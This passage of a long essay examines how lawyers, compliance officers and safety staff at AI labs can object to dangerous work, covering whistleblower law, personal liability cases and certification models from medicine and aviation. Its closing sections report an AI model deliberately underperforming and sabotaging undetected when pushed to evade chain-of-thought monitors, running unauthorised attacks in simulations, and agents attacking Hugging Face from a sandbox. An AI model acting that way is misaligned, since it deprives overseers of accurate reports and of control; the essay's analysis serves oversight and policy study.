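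A product lawyer at a San Francisco lab might be fired for telling the board that a training run breaks the company's safety framework, and therefore SB 53. California's rules require her to report up if the breach is likely to injure the company substantially, so she seems to have a claim. But *General Dynamics* covers only rules meant to protect the public at large, and the company could plausibly argue that the duty to report up exists to protect the client. Her position is worse if the run is dangerous but legal, because Arabian wrote that "disagreements over policy are not actionable".

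### What Sanford Wadler won

Sanford Wadler, general counsel of the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad, is one example of a lawyer whose claim succeeded. In a February 2013 memo, he told the board's audit committee that he suspected serious and prolonged bribery in the company's Chinese business. He hadn't told the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, because he thought senior managers must already know. The committee had him hire an outside law firm to investigate, and its chairman told Schwartz about the memo. Two days later, Schwartz told the head of human resources that Wadler had been "acting a little bizarre lately". In June, the outside firm reported finding no evidence of bribery in China, and Schwartz fired Wadler three days later.

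In 2017, a jury awarded Wadler $10.92 million: $2.96 million for lost income, another $2.96 million because the federal Dodd-Frank Act doubles back pay, and $5 million in punitive damages. On appeal, Judge Bennett (2019), in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories, Inc.*, struck out the doubling but upheld the rest under California law. That left about $8 million, according to the law firm Willkie (2019).

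Wadler won even though the investigators found no bribery in China, because he only had to reasonably believe that the violations he reported had occurred. A lawyer at an AI lab who reports a suspected breach doesn't have to be right either, which should be some encouragement. The trial judge also ruled that federal law let Wadler use privileged documents to prove his case.

But the appeal also exposed two gaps in the federal protection. Dodd-Frank doesn't cover someone who reports only inside the company, so it is of little use to California lawyers, who often have to report internally and are rarely allowed to report to outsiders. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does cover internal reports at listed companies, and Littler's *Retaliation and Whistleblower Claims by In-House Counsel* notes that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, lets in-house lawyers use it. But the act protects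 only reports of certain frauds and of breaches of securities regulators' rules. Bennett held that the statute against foreign bribery isn't one of those rules, and sent the Sarbanes-Oxley claim back to the trial court to decide whether to hold a new trial. If the act doesn't cover reports of foreign bribery, it almost certainly doesn't cover reports of a dangerous training run either, unless the company has misled investors about it.

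Wadler also waited more than five and a half years between his dismissal and the appeal ruling. Few product lawyers could wait that long, and a younger lawyer applying for jobs during that time would have to explain why she was suing her last employer.

### SB 53's two kinds of protection

California's SB 53 added protections for staff at AI labs from January 2026. They come in two tiers.

California's general whistleblower law protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, including a breach of SB 53. They can report to a government agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The protection applies even if reporting is part of the employee's job, so a company can't use the argument that defeated Kidwell in the Minnesota appeals court.

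The second tier protects what *California SB 53* (2025) calls "covered employees", the staff responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken a law. The first tier would not protect someone who reported a dangerous but legal run.

It is unclear which lawyers and compliance officers are covered employees. LawAI thinks a narrow reading might cover only part of the safety team, while a broad one might cover everyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights is one kind of critical safety incident. Anthropic's AI compliance officer designs and tests the procedures meant to satisfy laws on advanced AI, so she has a strong argument that she helps manage the risk. A lawyer who advises the safety team has a weaker argument, because the company can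 say she only advises the people who are responsible. A lawyer who only negotiates data licences is probably not covered.

Labs could settle most of this by listing in writing which jobs are covered. A lab that wants its lawyers to speak up has little reason to leave them off the list, at least for internal reports, which don't breach confidentiality.

SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. The employee has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A vague complaint from the company that she had been acting strangely would probably not meet that standard.

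A court can also quickly order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has retaliated. It must consider whether refusing would frighten other employees, and an appeal doesn't suspend the order. For a compliance officer who has just lost her job, this could help more than an award six years later. It may help a lawyer less, because the court in *General Dynamics* treated a client's right to dismiss a lawyer it no longer trusts as fundamental, and said a court couldn't order the company to take such a lawyer back. Judges may therefore hesitate to use SB 53 to keep a lawyer in her post.

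Other parts of the law are weaker. California can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating, compared with $1 million for breaking its safety framework, though the employee can also sue for damages. The danger that a covered employee reports must also meet SB 53's narrow definition of a catastrophic risk. Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that companies will spend years litigating terms like this. The law's threshold is 50 deaths, and an employee who has seen one alarming test result can hardly know whether an accident would kill 40 people or 60.

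LawAI notes that SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous internal channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause." An employee who reports a sincere but poorly supported worry may therefore have no claim under this part of the law if her manager works out who she is and retaliates. LawAI also warns that people may avoid a channel run by the in-house legal team, because that team's duty is to the company. A compliance officer outside the legal department, or an independent director, would be a better recipient.

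Protection also gives employees little reason to speak if nobody will act on the report. *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and Koch, describes a survey of staff at leading labs in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a survey from a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried, and California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, which shows that the office will act on at least some AI dangers. Ganz and Koch also object that SB 53 leaves individual employees to report specific catastrophic risks that it doesn't clearly require the companies to report. A company can withstand the consequences of an unwelcome report much more easily than an employee can.

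### Protection in Washington and Europe

Senator Charles Grassley proposed a broader federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. As Luskin describes it, the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors across the AI sector, and would protect their reports without requiring a minimum number of deaths. They would have to act in good faith but wouldn't have to prove that anyone had broken a law. The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, as SB 53 lets them do. It was still a proposal when Luskin compared it with SB 53 in October 2025, and it lapses if it hasn't passed by early January 2027.

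In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It covers employees, contractors and job applicants, as well as relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. If someone suffers harm after reporting, the law presumes it was retaliation unless the employer proves another reason. Unlike SB 53, the directive can also protect someone who goes to the press in an emergency or when the authorities fail to act.

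Anthropic's AI compliance officer, who is based in Dublin, should benefit from these rules. A colleague in San Francisco could send the same report to Brussels, but European law probably wouldn't stop an American employer from firing her. The directive also leaves national rules on legal privilege unchanged, so a European lawyer still has to check what she may reveal. It covers only breaches of the law, so SB 53's second tier gives more protection to someone reporting a danger that breaks no law.

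### The engineer's suit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer who had held a leading post at xAI, sued the company and its parent, SpaceX, in June 2026, in a case that is testing how California law applies to safety objections at an AI lab. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim alleges that he tried to put safeguards on the development of the chatbot Grok and that his supervisor, Jimmy Ba, rejected them even though Elon Musk expected proper safety testing. He also alleges that Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to brief the company's leaders on safety. The companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

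If xAI fired him in September 2025, that was about three months before SB 53 took effect, so he has to rely mainly on older California law. That probably explains why his complaint says xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts". The older whistleblower law protects reports of lawbreaking, so it helps him to describe the danger as future illegality. Under SB 53, a covered employee who reported a large enough danger wouldn't need to describe it that way.

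By the time he sued, Devin Kim had become president of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. An engineer known for objecting on safety grounds can find work with people who admire him for it. An in-house lawyer may find this harder, because many companies will wonder whether a lawyer who sued her last client might sue them too.

### Penalties for staying silent

SB 53 penalizes the company for breaking a safety framework, so the personal risk for a lawyer who notices a breach and ignores it is professional discipline or, if she is senior enough, perhaps a shareholder suit. Banking regulators have been more willing to pursue individuals.

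At Wells Fargo, employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began announcing settlements with former executives and charges against others. They included people whose jobs were to check on the business:

| Former post | Name | Penalty | How it came about |
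|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | John Stumpf | $17.5 million and a ban from banking | Settlement, 2020 |
| Head of the retail bank | Carrie Tolstedt | $17 million and a ban | Settlement, 2023 |
| General counsel | James Strother | $3.5 million | Settlement, 2021 |
| Chief risk officer | Michael Loughlin | $1.25 million | Settlement, 2020 |
| Chief auditor | David Julian | $7 million | OCC order, January 2025 |
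| Risk officer of the retail bank | Claudia Russ Anderson | $10 million and a ban | OCC order, January 2025 |

The OCC originally sought $5 million from Strother, $2 million from Julian and $5 million from Russ Anderson. Julian and Russ Anderson fought the charges, and the agency ultimately ordered them to pay far more than it had first sought. People can challenge such orders in a federal appeals court or negotiate them down, so they may end up paying less than the agency ordered.

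Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram until 2008. During his tenure, fraudsters used some of its outlets to collect money from their victims. In 2014, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency assessed a $1 million penalty against him personally. Haider argued that the law on anti-money-laundering programmes applied to companies and not to their compliance officers, but a federal judge disagreed in 2016. Haider settled the next year for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

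As part of the settlement, Haider accepted responsibility for failing to cut off outlets after seeing strong signs that they were involved in fraud. He also accepted responsibility for a structure in which the analysts who reported suspicious activity to the government generally didn't receive information from MoneyGram's fraud department. An AI lab could easily repeat that second failure if the team that sees agents escape doesn't share what it knows with the team that decides what to report.

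### Whether personal liability would help

The best argument for fining individuals is that shareholders pay a fine on the company, while the person who kept quiet keeps her salary. Personal liability also helps a lawyer raise objections with an impatient executive. "I could be fined for this" is easier to say than "I think you are being reckless", and harder to take as an insult.

Personal penalties matter little unless they are large or likely to be imposed. In the earlier invented example, a lawyer has $4 million in unvested shares and a 30% risk of dismissal if she objects, so her expected cost of objecting is $1.2 million. If a dismissed lawyer had a 40% chance of recovering the full value of her shares in court, that cost would fall to $720,000, before legal fees. If the penalty for silence were $3.5 million, as it was for Strother, the chance of having to pay it would need to be about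 21% for the two expected costs to be equal, and few regulators catch that large a share of silent lawyers. Stronger protection and personal penalties can each reduce the advantage of silence, but with these numbers neither removes it alone.

Critics of personal liability say that it drives good people out of the job. That is plausible for AI labs, since few people understand both the technology and the law, and most who do have other offers. Federal rules bar banks from covering civil penalties the OCC imposes on their officers, so the officers pay the fines themselves. An AI law with personal fines would need a similar rule to have much effect, and that rule would make the jobs harder to fill.

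Liability may also lead compliance officers to protect themselves by warning the board about every training run, until the directors stop reading the warnings. But a short, dated note that a model has passed a threshold without the promised safeguards both protects its writer and gives the board information it needs.

The most serious objection is that regulators may punish the people with the least power. The Wells Fargo cases only partly support it. Stumpf and Tolstedt paid far more than the general counsel, so the OCC didn't let the bosses escape by blaming their advisers. But it ordered Russ Anderson to pay eight times what the chief risk officer had agreed to pay, although he was senior to her. She reported to Tolstedt, who ran the business whose risks she was supposed to check. Her penalty was larger partly because he settled and she didn't, and the OCC also found that she had misled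 its examiners.

Lying to examiners is a much better ground for a penalty than misjudging a risk. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's head of enforcement, said in 2023 that his agency generally pursued compliance officers only if they had taken part in misconduct, misled regulators, or failed wholesale to do their jobs. A similar limit would suit AI labs, where experts often disagree about what a test result means. A compliance officer shouldn't owe millions for reasonably accepting researchers' mistaken explanation of an alarming result, but should for deleting that result from a report to the state.

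What a regulator can fairly demand also depends on what the officer had the power to do. The government's case against Haider rested partly on his authority to cut off a suspicious outlet. If an AI compliance officer can only advise, a regulator shouldn't penalise her for failing to stop a training run, but could fairly penalise her for hiding the danger from the people who could have stopped it.

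## Advice, sign-off and the power to stop a model

A lawyer's well-founded objection to a dangerous training run can reach the chief executive, who can still let the run continue. Whether the run stops depends largely on whether continuing it requires the lawyer's agreement.

### Who can override a refusal

Lawyers mostly give advice, and the person they advise makes the decision. A sign-off is an approval that the company's procedure requires, although a superior may be able to override a refusal. Someone with stop authority can halt work, and the people doing that work can't overrule her. Companies often describe these powers loosely, so it helps to ask who can override a refusal and who would learn of it.

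| Power | Example at an AI lab | Who can override a refusal | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | A lawyer tells a research director that a hacking test is too risky | The director | Perhaps nobody |
| Sign-off | Company procedure requires a compliance officer's approval before a model gets internet access | The officer's superiors, up to the chief executive | Anyone who reads the record of the exception, if someone keeps one |
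| Stop authority | The law forbids a training run without a named officer's certificate | A regulator or court, but no manager | The regulator |

A compliance officer may have stop authority over a research director but not over the chief executive, who can tell her to withdraw her objection. Letting the board see each override would help a little, because a chief executive who has to explain every override to the directors within a day will probably make fewer.

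By this test, when Che Chang, OpenAI's general counsel, says his lawyers will "put our foot down", he is describing advice, unless somebody needs their approval. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause an activity after an unexplained alert is harder to classify, because its strength depends on who can restart the activity. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman, the chief executive, to keep OpenAI's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. They had to ask because the pause was voluntary, so OpenAI could choose to end it.

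Managers can also avoid a sign-off without overriding anyone by deciding that the procedure doesn't apply. They might classify a new model as an update, or a training run as an experiment. Whoever decides whether a review is needed therefore holds much of the reviewer's power, and that decision can easily look like a legal question.

### Whether a model needed a safety review

OpenAI's deployment safety board is an internal panel, separate from the board of directors, that reviews models before release. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Sam Altman had wrongly told her a model could skip the board's review. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. A court in Oakland heard her recorded testimony in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI.

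*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Altman told Murati the legal department had decided a model didn't need to go through the safety board, according to her testimony. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI in 2021 as general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

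Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described the same episode in a memo to the independent directors shortly before they removed Altman in November 2023. Gizmodo, relaying an article in The New Yorker, reported that when Murati asked the general counsel about it, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Kwon may no longer have held that title, because Chang became general counsel in July 2023. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon had been general counsel, and he couldn't remember.

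Altman denies that he misled his colleagues. Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses, including Murati, who had testified that Altman lied to or deceived them. Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He attributed his removal to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. When the lawyer asked if he always told the truth, he said, "I'm sure there are some times in my life when I did not" (Ruwitch, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). His reported answers were about his honesty in general, not the safety board.

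The evidence that Altman misstated the legal advice is fairly good, but most of it comes from Murati. Sutskever took his screenshots from her and never spoke to Kwon about it. He testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge. Murati had direct knowledge and testified under oath, though she now runs a competitor of OpenAI.

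Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, while Murati said she had made sure it got one. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates*). But Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict doesn't settle who was right about a conversation between two executives.

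An innocent explanation is possible even if Murati's account is accurate. Lawyers often hedge, and if Kwon had said that an update to a model the panel had already reviewed might not need a second review, someone in a hurry could have heard that it didn't need one. That would be less damning for Altman, but the procedure would be no more reassuring, because the model would still have skipped its review if Murati had taken Altman's word for it.

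According to Murati, the chief executive here relied on the lawyers' authority to avoid a safety check, whereas people usually worry that a lab will ignore its lawyers. Citing the lawyers was useful because few engineers feel able to contradict a legal opinion, especially one they haven't seen. A respected legal department could therefore make a lab less safe if managers can cite its approval without producing it. The approval may also not address whether the model is dangerous, because a lawyer may properly consider only whether a law or contract requires a review.

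The episode also suggests that a lawyer may not have to do much to help. Kwon only had to answer Murati truthfully when she asked him. He didn't need to understand the model, threaten to resign or go to the board. But Murati was senior enough to send the model for review whatever Altman had said, and the same answer to a junior engineer might have changed nothing.

A lab could guard against such misunderstandings by putting legal clearances in writing. The lawyer would send the safety panel a short note naming the model, the question and the answer, and the panel would not accept an executive's report of what the lawyers think. The panel itself should decide whether a model needs review. According to Gizmodo, The New Yorker also reported that Altman had assured the directors a safety panel had approved GPT-4, and that a director discovered this was a misrepresentation after asking for the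 documents.

A review can also fail when another company already has the model. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the safety board had evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before models became more powerful.

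### When executives need a lawyer's permission

The best data on what a lawyer's sign-off can achieve come from executives' trading in their own companies' shares. Executives often know their company's results before the public does, and it is illegal for them to trade on that knowledge. Many companies forbid executives to trade for a period around each earnings announcement, and many also require the general counsel to approve each trade.

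Jagolinzer, Larcker and Taylor (2011), in *Corporate Governance and the Information Content of Insider Trades*, studied trades by directors, senior officers and large shareholders at companies whose exact trading rules they had obtained. An early version of the study covered 260 companies, according to *General counsel make a difference in corporate governance, specifically insider trading*. About 80% of the companies required the general counsel to approve insiders' trades. The researchers measured how much insiders gained in the 180 days after each trade, beyond what the risk of the shares would explain. An insider gains when shares rise after she buys or fall after she sells. Someone who regularly gains more than the risk explains probably knows something other investors don't.

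| Trades by insiders | Average gain per day |
|---|---|
| Company doesn't require the general counsel's approval | 0.03% |
| Company requires approval | −0.01% |
| Inside a restricted window, all trades | 0.06% |
| Inside a restricted window, with the general counsel's approval | −0.01% |

The difference between the first two rows is 0.04% a day, or about 7.2% over 180 days ($72,000 on $1 million of shares). Inside the restricted windows, the difference is 0.07% a day, or 12.6% over the same period. Trades also predicted whether the company's next earnings would surprise investors, but only when the general counsel hadn't approved them.

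The windows alone had little effect. About 24% of the insiders' trades took place inside them, and those trades earned more than trades at other times. So a written rule against trading at sensitive times seems to have worked only when executives had to get a particular person's permission. A safety framework that doesn't require anyone's sign-off may have the same weakness.

Jagolinzer and colleagues tested whether companies that require approval are simply more honest or have insiders with fewer secrets to exploit, and found evidence against both explanations. The requirement was more common at companies where insiders had a larger advantage over other investors, and the difference in insider profits remained when the researchers compared companies with similar advantages. Companies with the requirement also had not shown lower insider profits in earlier periods. However, a company that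 adopts the requirement may tighten other controls at the same time, and those could explain some of the effect.

The result is encouraging because the executives who ask for permission often outrank the lawyer. But the lawyers may not have refused many trades. Some executives with inside knowledge may have decided not to ask, which would still count as success.

But a share trade is one of the easiest things for a lawyer to stop. Insider trading is a crime, the lawyer knows when the results are due, and a refusal protects the executive from prosecution while only delaying his trade. If a lawyer refuses to approve a training run, the research director may lose months of work, and he was never at risk of prosecution. Lawyers don't always behave well even in their own trading. University of Michigan's *Why general counsels don’t stop corporate crime* (2016) describes research into why general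 counsel fail to prevent fraud, including some who sold their own shares on inside knowledge of it.

### The Twitter staff who limited access

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, Twitter employees kept the company from carrying out an instruction from Elon Musk in late 2022, after he bought it in October. Twitter was bound by an FTC order on how it handled users' data. It had agreed to a stricter version of the order in May 2022 and paid $150 million, after using phone numbers that people had provided for security to target advertising.

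Two weeks later, Twitter's chief information security officer, Lea Kissner, chief privacy officer, Damien Kieran, and chief compliance officer, Marianne Fogarty, resigned. The FTC said it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern". The resignations alerted the regulator and the public far more effectively than an internal memo would have, but they also removed the executives with the most formal responsibility for obeying the order.

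In December, Musk told staff to give outside writers wide access to the company's systems so they could examine internal records for the "Twitter Files", a series of articles about how it had moderated political speech. Longtime information security employees thought this could expose users' private data and violate the order, so they had employees look up material for the writers instead. The writers never got direct access, the Sun Journal reported. FTC chair Lina Khan wrote in February 2024 that staff were "right to be concerned", because Musk had directed actions that would have violated the order.

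Khan's letter defended her agency's investigation, which House Republicans had attacked as harassment of Musk, so she had a reason to stress how close Twitter had come to a breach. The investigation was still open, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Twitter had asked a court to end the order, complaining that the FTC was using it as "a license for invasive scrutiny", according to CyberScoop's *FTC faces pressure from Twitter, Republicans over privacy investigation*. Even so, The Washington Times (2024) acknowledged in its report on the letter that the employees might have saved the company an expensive fine by disregarding Musk's orders.

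These employees were security staff, not lawyers, and no procedure gave them the authority to stop the owner. But they controlled access to the systems, so they had to carry out any instruction to open them. They could cite an order from a regulator that had recently cost the company $150 million and was still watching it. They also found a way for Musk to get most of what he wanted. The writers had to ask an employee for each record, but the articles still appeared.

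Staff at an AI lab will likewise have a better chance if they can change how the company does something rather than prevent it. For example, a compliance officer could allow a hacking test on computers with no internet connection, which would give the research director nearly everything he asked for. There may be no such compromise if the danger comes from the model's abilities rather than from how staff test it.

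### The person who certifies each batch of medicine

In the EU, a drug manufacturer can't sell a batch of medicine until a "Qualified Person" certifies it. No lawyer at an AI lab is known to have a similar power over a model's release. Directive 2001/83/EC, the EU's main law on medicines for people, requires every manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person available at all times. She certifies in a register that the company made and checked each batch according to the law and the medicine's licence. If she doesn't certify a batch, managers can't overrule her by deciding to accept the risk.

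A Qualified Person normally needs a degree in pharmacy, chemistry or a related subject and two years of practical experience in testing medicines. The manufacturer must give her the facilities to do the job. It must also tell the regulator immediately if it replaces her unexpectedly, so firing her for refusing a batch could lead an inspector to ask what was wrong with the batch.

The requirement also protects the public when the Qualified Person fails to act. If she is too nervous to decide, the batch stays in the warehouse, whereas a training run continues if an in-house lawyer is too nervous to object. She also doesn't have to discover the problem on her own, because the company must bring her the records if it wants her signature.

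The law doesn't require her to be independent. She may be an ordinary employee, and an owner who has the qualifications can even certify his own company's medicines. The system relies instead on her personal responsibility and professional standing, a regulator that inspects the factory, and a licence that specifies precisely what each tablet should contain and how to test it.

That standard can miss a danger. In 2018, European regulators began recalling valsartan, a blood-pressure drug, after tests found a probable carcinogen in the active ingredient from a Chinese supplier. Regulators traced the contamination to a 2012 change in the manufacturing process. Qualified Persons had been certifying batches for years, apparently in good faith, because the required tests didn't look for that substance. AI labs would face this problem constantly, because each new model may have abilities that nobody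 has written a test for.

### The Boeing engineers who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so American law lets it delegate some of the work to employees of the manufacturer. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 people at the company could decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design met its safety rules. Boeing paid them, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw them.

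Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. A House committee investigating the crashes reported in 2020 that Boeing's delegated engineers knew of some warning signs but did not tell the FAA. In a 2012 simulator test, for example, a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, although Boeing's safety analysis assumed about four seconds.

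In a 2016 Boeing survey of the delegated engineers, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to the committee. Until 2009, the FAA appointed such engineers individually, and they dealt directly with its staff. After that, Boeing's managers chose and supervised them, so an engineer who wanted to refuse an approval had to disappoint the people who decided her pay.

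The Qualified Person also depends on her employer, so dependence alone doesn't explain the difference. She signs for a whole batch, whereas hundreds of Boeing engineers each judged part of an aircraft. Every one of them could have done a defensible job while nobody understood how MCAS would behave in a crash. She also checks batch after batch of a known product against a specification that a regulator has approved, while the Boeing engineers had to judge a new design under a deadline set by competition with Airbus. Delaying the MAX would also have cost Boeing far more than delaying one batch costs a drug company.

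A new AI model is more like a new airliner than another batch of tablets. Its developers are unsure what it can do, many teams build parts of it, and a competitor is close behind. If a legislature gave lab employees the power to certify models and changed nothing else, the results would probably be closer to Boeing's.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each delegated engineer for large airliners and set penalties for managers who interfere with them. The same law led to a panel of outside experts, which reported in February 2024, five years after the second crash. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised the unit and made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against the engineers, particularly through salaries and layoff rankings.

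### What a certifier of AI models would need

A certifier of AI models would need a law that forbids a lab to go ahead without her certificate. If only company policy required it, the chief executive could waive the policy, and the certificate would be just a sign-off. In June 2026, Altman urged Congress to reject required approvals before release and instead fund testing by the Commerce Department (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). Government testers might well find dangers that a company had missed, but unless they or someone else could withhold permission, the company could still release the model.

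The law would also have to specify when the certifier acts. Medicine stays in a warehouse until the Qualified Person certifies it, but a model can do harm during training and testing, before there is a finished product to inspect. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox that was supposed to contain them as the warehouse contains medicine. The certifier would therefore have to approve starting a very large training run, continuing it after the model passes a danger threshold, giving the model access to the internet or the company's systems, and releasing the model.

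At each step she would need something definite to certify, because nobody can honestly certify that a frontier model is safe. She could certify that staff ran the required tests, that she had seen the complete results, and that the safeguards the framework promises for those results were working. These checks would have caught a missing safeguard, but not a danger for which no test existed. State standards like those California's governor has recommended would give her a firmer basis than a framework the company can loosen.

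The post should go to a technically trained person with a small staff and direct access to test records. She shouldn't be acting as the company's lawyer, because California's duty of confidentiality could then stop her from explaining a refusal to the regulator.

The Twitter case suggests giving her some practical control as well. A large training run depends on software that assigns it thousands of chips. The lab could set that software to require both her credential and the research director's for any run above a certain size. An executive could still order an engineer to remove the restriction, but doing so would involve more people and leave a record.

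A lab shouldn't be able to punish its certifier quietly. A board committee could set her pay, in cash rather than shares, and the company could be required to notify the regulator before dismissing her or cutting her salary. The rule on laying off staff should cover her too, given what the panel found at Boeing. The regulator would need enough staff to investigate each notice. One certifier and a few deputies at each lab would be easier to supervise than 1,500 engineers, and each would be less likely to assume that somebody else had checked.

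She will also sometimes be wrong, and executives will notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she reviews 20 steps a year, one of which is dangerous. She stops 80% of dangerous steps and, by mistake, 10% of safe ones. In an average year she stops 0.8 dangerous steps and 1.9 safe ones, so about 70% of her refusals are mistakes, even though she is right about most steps. If each mistaken refusal delays the lab by two weeks, it loses nearly four weeks a year. That delay is small compared with a catastrophe but large compared with a minor data leak, so the law should reserve her power for severe risks.

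Executives facing such delays need a way to appeal, or they will press her to change her mind. The appeal should go to the regulator, which should decide within perhaps a week, and the run should stay paused until then. She would become reckless about causing delays if the regulator upheld every refusal, and her certificate would again be only advisory if the regulator always sided with the company.

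A legally required certificate would also help the lab's ordinary lawyers. If a product lawyer heard that a run had started without one, they could tell the research director that the run was illegal, and the director could check the register himself.

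## How dedicated safety teams compare

The researchers and engineers on AI labs' safety teams already have the technical training that someone with the power to certify AI models would need. They test what a model can do, study the causes of unwanted behaviour and build safeguards. They usually learn of a danger before a lawyer does, and understand it better. But they have no professional licence, no settled duty to take a concern to the board, and usually no power to stop work that executives want to continue.

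### Reading a test result

In early August 2026, after internal tests, OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI responded by expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A lawyer could not have made that finding because it required knowing how to test a model's hacking ability.

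Technical staff can also misjudge what they see. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, saw no need to stop the hacking test after the June 27 alert. People who watch agents behave strangely every day may come to see this as normal.

Still, a safety researcher is much less likely than a lawyer to misread a reassuring number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor, so the lower count doesn't show that it was about twice as safe, as a lawyer might conclude. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test, and sometimes commit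 sabotage, without being detected.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors flag 80 of those cases, while they flag 40 cases for a newer model. If the monitors still catch 80% of misbehaviour, the newer model misbehaved only 50 times. If they now catch 40%, it misbehaved 100 times, as often as the older model, but hid it better.

OpenAI had reason to prefer the more favourable explanation, since Astra evaded monitors mostly when researchers told it to and did better than Sol on other alignment tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Later that month, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a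 good call*). This result is also hard to interpret, because the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation.

Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried by the trend of decreasing [chain-of-thought] monitorability", the newsletter Transformer reported. Lawyers should worry too, because they depend on researchers to tell them what a model is doing, and researchers can't do that if they no longer know themselves.

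### What a licence would add

A safety researcher can object to a training run because it is dangerous, even if it breaks no law. Her colleagues will see the objection as part of her job, but they may think a lawyer who raises it is overstepping. Safety staff are therefore most useful on work that is legal but reckless, which is where lawyers are weakest.

Other experts can disagree with a safety researcher, and executives can choose whom to believe. In mid-August, OpenAI said it was pausing some work on its models over safety concerns. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed. But a researcher at either company who disagreed with her employer could not have appealed to an outside authority to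 settle the question.

A lawyer whose manager asks her to ignore a serious breach of the law can often reply that she has a duty to report it to more senior people in the company, and that she could lose her licence if she doesn't. A safety researcher has no comparable rule to cite. Her employer may have a policy telling her to escalate concerns, but the employer can change that policy.

Safety staff without a law licence are also freer than in-house lawyers to speak to the authorities. California's strict duty to keep a client's secrets doesn't bind them, and SB 53 protects many of them if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general.

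Some safety staff have more power to interrupt work than a lawyer who can only advise. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a model's work. It also introduced what the OpenAI system card calls "blocking" alignment evaluations, which a model has to go through before employees can use it widely. Work that didn't comply with the new safeguards stayed paused until it did. The card doesn't make clear who can override a failed evaluation or restart stopped work. If an executive can do both, the evaluation is a sign-off step that doesn't give safety staff the authority to stop work.

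### Three dismissals at OpenAI

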